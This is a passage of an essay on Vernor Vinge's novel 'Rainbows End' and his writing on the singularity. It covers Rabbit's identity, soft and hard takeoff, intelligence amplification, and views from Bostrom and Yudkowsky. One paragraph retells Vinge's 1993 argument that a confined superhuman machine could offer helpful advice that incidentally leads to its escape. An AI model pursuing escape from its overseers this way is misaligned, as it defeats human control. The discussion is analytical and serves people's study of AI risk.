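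By the end, Rabbit, Braun's supposed fourteen-year-old, has run both sides of a riot, broken into two governments' analyst pools and compromised the hardware that all security depends on. A gifted person with thousands of affiliates might do this, though it sounds impossible for a child. Children in this San Diego are used to doing extraordinary things with other people's help, and thirteen-year-old Miri had taken over a graduate student's wearable computer. Rabbit is also vain and spiteful, and it loses its temper with a girl who outwits it.

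If Rabbit is one person, though, that person would still remember Vaz's secret after the revocation. Rabbit's last threat was to expose Vaz, and it would not need any files to send the Americans an anonymous note. Yet the Indian, European and Japanese services can blame Rabbit for the attack on Alice, and nobody contradicts them in the closing chapters. A criminal might keep quiet while half the world was searching for him, and Carlos does think Rabbit may be lying low. But silence would be unlike Rabbit, which could hardly ever resist showing off.

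Rabbit could also be a group. After the attack, Vaz thinks of "the minds behind Rabbit" and wonders whether they have been reduced to ignorance. The early estimate left a 35 percent chance that Rabbit was sharing its plans with others. But chapter 25 describes one mind with no colleagues to consult, which doesn't fit well with a committee whose members take turns playing Rabbit. A group of people who contribute without knowing the plan would fit much better, but it would hardly differ from Alexander's network.

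There is no sharp line between the human reading and the network reading. Suppose Rabbit began as a boy who hired people on answer boards, and over the years they did more and more of the thinking. At some point it would make more sense to use the name Rabbit for the whole arrangement than for the boy. If anyone could find and question him after the revocation, they would learn how much of Rabbit was in his head.

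Rabbit believes it gave Vaz plenty of clues about where its powers came from, including some carrot greens. In chapter 32, Vaz admits that the carrot greens in Mumbai were a clear enough clue and that he ignored them because he wanted so much to win. He thinks of Rabbit as the "Next Very Bad Thing", which sounds like more than a clever teenager, but he doesn't say what kind of thing he means.

### What Vinge said, and the sequel

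Alexander suspects that Vinge left Rabbit's identity open on purpose, and he doesn't mind, because an unanswered question gives readers something to play with. Vinge may also have been saving the answer for the sequel he was already planning, which Brand mentioned in his review. No details of the sequel's plot seem to have become public.

Vinge (2007) discussed AI in general in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation. The foundation's summary of the talk, including the questions, does not mention Rabbit. According to the summary, Vinge still thought superhuman AI was the most likely future and expected it to arrive with shocking suddenness. He doubted that such machines would exterminate people, because he thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup that can function without massive connectivity. He answered "About four hours" when someone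 asked how long the machines might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

The remark about backups closely fits the end of the novel. When Rabbit's connections fail, it has to rely on Robert and Miri, who continue without it and find the mice by ear. This dependence doesn't reveal what Rabbit is, since a human fixer who did everything through the network would need their help just as much. The four hours fit less well, because Rabbit has been growing for twelve weeks and still can't read a biology database without sleeping on it.

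Vinge kept thinking about minds of this general sort. He gave a talk called "Species of Mind" in 2010 and again in 2013, and one called "Group Minds" in 2012, according to the list in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The title "Group Minds" would suit Alexander's theory, but it is weak evidence about Rabbit in particular, because Vinge had been writing about group minds since at least 1993.

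Vinge next returned to his other fictional universe with *Children of the Sky*, the long-awaited sequel to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, due in October 2011 according to Reactor's *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011). He had suggested to Locus a ten-year wait for the book about Rabbit, which would have ended in 2018, but he died in 2024 without publishing it.

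## Vinge's case for a slow, human-centred route to superintelligence

Vinge left Rabbit unexplained, but in essays and talks he described how superhuman minds might appear and what people could do beforehand to improve their chances. He believed a slow transition would be much safer than a sudden one, and that amplifying human intelligence might help slow it. He never fully trusted this argument, and some of his doubts reappear in *Rainbows End*.

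### Soft and hard takeoffs

In his September 2005 talk, Vinge asked how long the passage through the singularity would take. In a soft takeoff it takes years, and people may never agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff comes without obvious warning and takes perhaps less than 100 hours. His example of a hard takeoff was "Blood Music", a 1983 story by Greg Bear in which a biologist's altered cells become intelligent and spread.

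Vinge gave no calculation for the 100 hours, but a simple one gives a similar figure. If the first superhuman machine took two days to design a better one, and each successor took half as long as the one before, the whole series would be over within four days, or 96 hours, however many generations followed. This assumes that nothing delays the later steps. If each new machine had to wait for a factory or a long experiment, the transition could take years.

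Vinge imagined that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a company's marketing success, or at the climax of an arms race. Any warning signs would be like those before an avalanche or an earthquake, too late for anyone to plan. In 1993, he had pictured the researchers being astonished, since all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and they were only adjusting some parameters.

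Vinge told the USENIX audience in April 2005 that a soft takeoff might give people time to plan, and even to "create good feeling with the new entities". But he didn't claim that it was the more likely outcome, and he thought the approach he was recommending might well fail. In the September talk he called a hard takeoff plausible and perhaps likely, and in his 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation he still expected superhuman AI to arrive suddenly.

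### Why he ruled out a ban

In 1993, Vinge thought that a law forbidding the research to gain time would fail, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that gave up an advance would only ensure that somebody else got it first. His example of such a law came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where machines that imitate the human mind are illegal. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Mike Godwin for the libertarian magazine Reason, he said that governments would find it very hard to block the singularity unless they blew up the world, and that they were somewhat more likely to pervert it.

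He also rejected the idea of building a superhuman machine and keeping it locked up. In the 1993 essay he asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who could use that time to devise helpful advice that would incidentally lead to an escape. Vinge argued that building rules into the machine would not solve the problem either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer a machine with looser ones.

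All of this depends on competition, and competitors can ignore a ban most easily when they can hide their work. In *Rainbows End* Vinge makes hiding difficult because governments control the hardware, and they could at least try to limit what people run on it. But Alfred Vaz, who runs the most dangerous forbidden project in the book, is a senior officer of one of these governments. A ban in this world might stop hobbyists but not the officials who enforce it. That fits the 2005 talk, where Vinge conceded that nobody could ban secret military research.

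### What amplification was supposed to add

Even if nobody can stop the transition, people may be able to influence how it starts. Vinge compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small nudge, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He thought IA was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, and engineers could add to that mind without first working out what it was.

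An easier route to superintelligence is not necessarily safer. Vinge had hoped that listing possible IA projects would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but he ended up sure only that the projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

Vinge was more hopeful twelve years later. He still gave no proof that IA was safe, but he saw three attractions in it. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, including many who never thought about the singularity. It might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, so that someone could give those events "thoughtful consideration and control" even if the transition went no slower. Together with the Internet, it might also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and offer advice.

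The second attraction matters most to the argument, but it has a weakness. Vinge had pointed out in 1993 that advances in AI often help IA, and vice versa. Better tools would therefore help the people building a superhuman machine as well as the people trying to make it safe. Suppose the machine needs ten more years of work and the safety problem needs fifteen. If new tools double the speed of both, the machine is ready in five years and the safety work in seven and a half, so the machine still comes first. IA changes the order only if it improves people's foresight more than their ability to build things, and Vinge didn't explain why it would.

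Vinge (2010) was more guarded at a conference on applications of AI. He said many enthusiasts found IA comforting, since a person who keeps getting smarter might find the singularity no stranger than earlier technological revolutions. He did not think extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but he said it could come gradually. He paraphrased the science fiction writer David Brin, who imagined computers as an extra layer of the brain that would supply processing power while the living part went on supplying desires and goals.

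In the same talk he noted that such a partnership could become lopsided, because there are only a few billion people, however good their networks are, while the machines have much more room to grow. He claimed only that people and their first enhancements have a head start, so they can keep up with early events and perhaps influence them.

### Gannis's objection

Mike Gannis, a friend whom Vinge thanks in the acknowledgements of *Rainbows End*, feared intelligence amplification. As Vinge retold it in 2005, Gannis argued that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, which may now be useless or even suicidal, and that a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. If people were going to turn themselves into gods, the only person Gannis would trust to go first was himself.

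Vinge accepted all of this except the last part. An informal reviewer of the 1993 essay had already given him a similar warning, that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added in the essay that evolution makes people treat competition as deadly, even in a world where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises.

Gannis's argument about people is stronger than his argument about machines. A designed mind would be gentler only if its designers knew how to leave the violence out. Engineers train today's language models on vast amounts of human writing rather than designing them from first principles, and that writing contains plenty of the baggage Gannis wanted to avoid. This makes his alternative less attractive, but it does not make an amplified human safer.

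To reduce the danger, Vinge wanted much more encouragement for public research on intelligence amplification, since secret military work would go on regardless. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from the public research, because he considered humanity as a whole wiser than any individual.

Wide access protects well against a tyrant, whom many equally capable people can watch and resist, but poorly against a weapon that one person can use once. Vinge told Godwin in the Reason interview that terrorism could eventually threaten humanity's existence if technology let anyone having "a bad hair day" devastate continents. Vaz uses the same phrase in the novel to justify mind control. Giving more people powerful tools produces more wise advisers, but also more people who could do something terrible. Vinge hoped that citizens with deep knowledge, a very broad view of their own interests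 and constant vigilance would outweigh the danger, but he didn't describe how they would catch a lone attacker.

He also saw that amplification might not keep people human even if everything went well. In the 1993 essay, his best outcome was for humans to become their own successors. But he thought a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing or repeat itself like a loop of tape. Once it had grown enough, it might feel little connection with the person it used to be. A human-centred route could therefore lead, more slowly, to something as strange as a designed machine.

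### How the argument fares in the novel

Vinge shows amplification as part of ordinary life in chapter 33, on the school's demonstration night. The performers are on the vocational track, for students who cannot master the newest tools. The Radner twins send a huge railway bridge around the Earth and apparently shake the bleachers by taking over the building's maintenance system. Two girls, Lisa and Sandi, show a water filter that can search for whatever impurities the user chooses. Their graphics are crude, but Juan has heard that they already have a buyer.

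Afterwards the parents are proud and a little uneasy. Ms. Chumlig has turned their children into clever creatures who can do things the parents never mastered, though "not into supermen." The early part of a soft takeoff might look roughly like this to the people living through it, with obvious improvement but no identifiable day on which it became alarming.

Chapter 34 has a more intimate example. Xiu Xiang lives with Robert's former wife, Lena, a psychiatrist whose bone disease has bent her almost double. Lena looks out through Xiu's eyes and silently coaches her through conversations. Xiu has never understood people, but some people at Fairmont High now think she is a genius at human relations. The two also post anonymous advice for people they met that day. Xiu thinks they have become "something rather remarkable" and wonders what either of them would be alone.

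Lena and Xiu are very close to the "combination organism" that Vinge had proposed making out of human teams in 1993, and they need no superhuman machine. Xiu has also learned that when Lena shrugs and says she doesn't know, she means that something will never happen. But Lena still distrusts Robert for the same reason as before, and refuses to believe he has changed even though she has watched him through Xiu's eyes and Xiu tells her he has.

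The people who have to keep up with the most dangerous events suffer much more from the effort. In chapter 35, Miri learns that her mother, Alice, has returned to just-in-time training before recovering from the breakdown it made possible. Miri's father is away on a mission and out of contact. Stoddard observed in his review that the novel's networks of analysts need highly skilled managers and strain even their abilities. If keeping up requires people to do what Alice does, Vinge's gentler route still harms some of them.

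Vinge also raises Gannis's worry through Robert, whose cruelty was as famous as his poetry. In the same chapter, Zulfikar Sharif asks him whether his talent and his malevolence were "a package deal". Sharif doubts it. He also wonders whether Robert became decent because of the cure or because of new experiences, like Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. Robert refuses to be the subject of a thesis, but his answer would matter to anyone who hoped to remove the baggage and keep the intelligence. If talent and malevolence come together, an improved brain would have to be either dangerous or unintelligent. If experience can make people decent, a slow route is preferable because it gives them time to have those experiences.

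The novel is least encouraging about relying on large numbers of people for safe advice, because a crowd can answer a question wisely only if someone has thought to ask it. On the night of the break-in, millions of people are paying close attention to the UCSD campus, but they are watching the riot, as Rabbit intended, and not the laboratories.

### Where Vinge filed "Fast Times"

In the 2005 talk, Vinge listed possible paths to the singularity, with examples from fiction under each. He put "Fast Times at Fairmont High" under both IA as the outcome of bioscience and fine-grained distributed systems, which means huge numbers of small networked processors spread through the physical world. He did not put it under IA as the "radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interfaces, even though nearly everyone in the story's San Diego wears a computer. His examples for that path were Poul Anderson's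 "Kings Who Die" and his own early story about the chimpanzee, "Bookworm, Run!".

Both choices make sense. Juan has his pills and William has his new nervous system, and the wearables would display much less without the nodes scattered over the landscape. By "radical endpoint" Vinge probably meant something like the chimpanzee's direct link to a computer, which is far more radical than contact lenses.

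The classification covers only the 2001 story because the talk came before the novel's publication. Goldstein's 2004 article connected the second story to intimate interfaces, so Vinge evidently did not think the setting belonged to only one path. Still, wearables are better understood as the visible part of the system. Much of the added ability comes from medicine, sensors in the landscape and other people.

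Vinge's use of the term IA also narrowed. In 1993 it covered networks as well as interfaces. The weblog Gizmodo reported a later list of five scenarios, in which IA meant only human-computer interfaces. The list had separate entries for biomedical improvement, the Internet together with its users, and embedded processors, a scenario Vinge called Digital Gaia.

The safety argument relies on the hope that many people will offer good advice, which depends mainly on the Internet scenario. In Digital Gaia, the network of processors becomes the superhuman being, and people need not be part of it. McCauley (2009) asked Vinge in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* whether the singularity was on schedule, and Vinge answered that embedded networks were advancing fastest and that "Pure AI has been in eclipse". Yet he had used Digital Gaia at USENIX to illustrate a soft takeoff. A route can therefore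 be slow without being human-centred, so people who want both have to argue for each separately.

### Whether the novel shows a singularity

Reviewers differed on how close the San Diego of *Rainbows End* is to the singularity. In *Book Note*, David Dyer-Bennet, who read an advance copy in November 2005, found "no mention of singularity" but thought Vinge was showing a near-singularity situation that many of the adults living in it could no longer understand. Blogcritics' *Book Review* similarly placed the novel in a transition period between the present and the singularity, and Sauve's *Rainbows End, Vernor Vinge* called its future "barely pre-Singularity".

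Others thought the Singularity had begun. The group weblog Chicago Boyz found its "first stirrings" in the climax, and James Pulizzi, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, called Rabbit "the sign of Singularity". The economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* that the novel contains an AI that emerges from the internet, though he considered augmented reality the book's key technology. Colin Harvey, in his review for Strange Horizons, instead read the book as a straight-line extrapolation from the present and took the Mysterious Stranger for a terrorist's avatar.

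Much of this is a disagreement about Rabbit. Vinge's definition of the singularity requires a superhuman mind. If Rabbit is a gifted person with many helpers, Harvey's reading is enough. If Rabbit is an AI, it may still be only what Vinge in 1993 called weakly superhuman, a humanlike mind that runs faster. He doubted that such a mind would tell people much about the future. He suggested that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years might not produce a single human insight.

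Dyer-Bennet's point about comprehension offers another way to judge the changes in San Diego, which are hard to follow but still the kind that a person can learn. Vinge's favourite comparison for the singularity was the rise of humans among the animals, and animals cannot learn to catch up with humans. Robert and Xiu start the novel bewildered by machines that children use easily, but they catch up by going to school, and by the end both are doing work that other people value.

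One character seems to feel that humanity has crossed a threshold. In chapter 34 Tommie Parker gives Robert a square of plastic that cost him $19.99. It holds the contents of the British Museum and the British Library, nearly the whole human record up to 2000. He suggests that Robert put it on the wall as a reminder that "it's all we ever were". If the takeoff is soft, people living through it would probably argue about it much as the reviewers did.

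### Bostrom's comparison of the routes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the possible routes more systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered AI, copying a human brain in detail into a computer, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought that machines would eventually far surpass anything biology could do, and that a takeoff would probably be fast, or at least take no more than a few years.

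Bostrom was sceptical about the interfaces that Vinge had discussed in 1993. Vinge had estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. Bostrom replied to proposals of this sort that healthy people's eyes already take in data very quickly, and that the limit is how fast the brain can make sense of it. He argued that an implant would carry surgical risks and offer little that a person could not get from a screen. His argument is also a fair defence of Vinge's contact lenses, which need no surgery.

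He took biology more seriously. He estimated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could raise a child's expected IQ by about 11 points, if scientists could identify most of the relevant genetic differences, which they could not. Repeating the selection over several generations could produce people more intelligent than anyone who has lived. He expected better networks and organisations to improve groups' problem-solving more gradually.

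Bostrom also gave a reason missing from Vinge's case. Engineers can often build a machine by trial and error, but they may get only one chance to control a superhuman one. Control therefore depends more on foresight, and more intelligent people should have more of it. He concluded that enhancement would probably help on balance, even though it would also speed up work on AI. The argument is reasonable, but foresight takes more than intelligence, since Vaz is highly intelligent and still hires Rabbit.

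### Enhancing people first

Some people who fear superhuman AI now want to make humans smarter before anyone builds it. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to work on superhuman AI. Yudkowsky has argued that humanity could use such a halt to produce people intelligent enough to make the machine safe. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the same institute, compared possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) and favoured work on the genes of future children.

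Embryo selection is slow because children take a long time to grow up. If a clinic selected an embryo at the end of 2026, the child would turn 25 in about 2052, more than twenty years after the end of Vinge's window for the singularity. Changing adults' genes would be quicker, but nobody has shown that it can make them more intelligent. Ordinary tools are faster still, and their speed was the main attraction of IA for Vinge, but the people building AI can use them too.

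These proposals reverse Vinge's reasoning. He turned to IA because he thought a ban would fail, and he expected amplification to continue alongside AI. Yudkowsky's plan needs a ban that works for decades, during which any country or company that broke it might gain an enormous advantage. If Vinge was right about competition, the enhanced children would arrive too late. But if a ban can hold, his main reason for settling for IA disappears, and enhancement becomes one of several ways people could use the extra time.

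Gannis's objection is stronger here, because a small group of exceptionally intelligent people is close to the elite that worried Vinge's reviewer. His remedy was to give the benefits to as many people as possible, which would take longer than producing a few geniuses.

### Whether people can keep up

According to Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence*, Vinge was still recommending tournaments for teams of humans and computers after the novel came out, as one way for people to stay involved while machines got smarter. He noted that Garry Kasparov had suggested them too. Kasparov had played such a match in 1998, when he was world chess champion. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were so good at directing their machines.

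For some years, a person and a chess program together played better than either alone, which was a good result for intelligence amplification (IA). But programs then became so strong that a person who overrules one now usually makes the move worse. The combination may stay useful for longer in research, which is much less well defined than chess because somebody has to decide which problems are worth solving.

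The research most important to Vinge's argument is on AI itself, where companies already use their models to help write the code for later ones. A researcher who gets more done this way is an example of IA by almost any definition, and in Brin's picture humans still supply the goals. That fits Vinge's modest claim in 2010 that people can keep up with early events.

A supervisor who no longer does the work, though, may slowly lose the skill to notice mistakes in it, as the doctors in the Polish study apparently did. People would then still choose the goals, but they would be less able to tell whether the machines were meeting them.

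This kind of keeping up also does little for Vinge's larger hope that amplification would let large numbers of thoughtful people watch the approach to superhuman intelligence and advise on it. An AI company's own employees supervise its research, and everyone else mostly learns how well they are doing when the company decides to publish.
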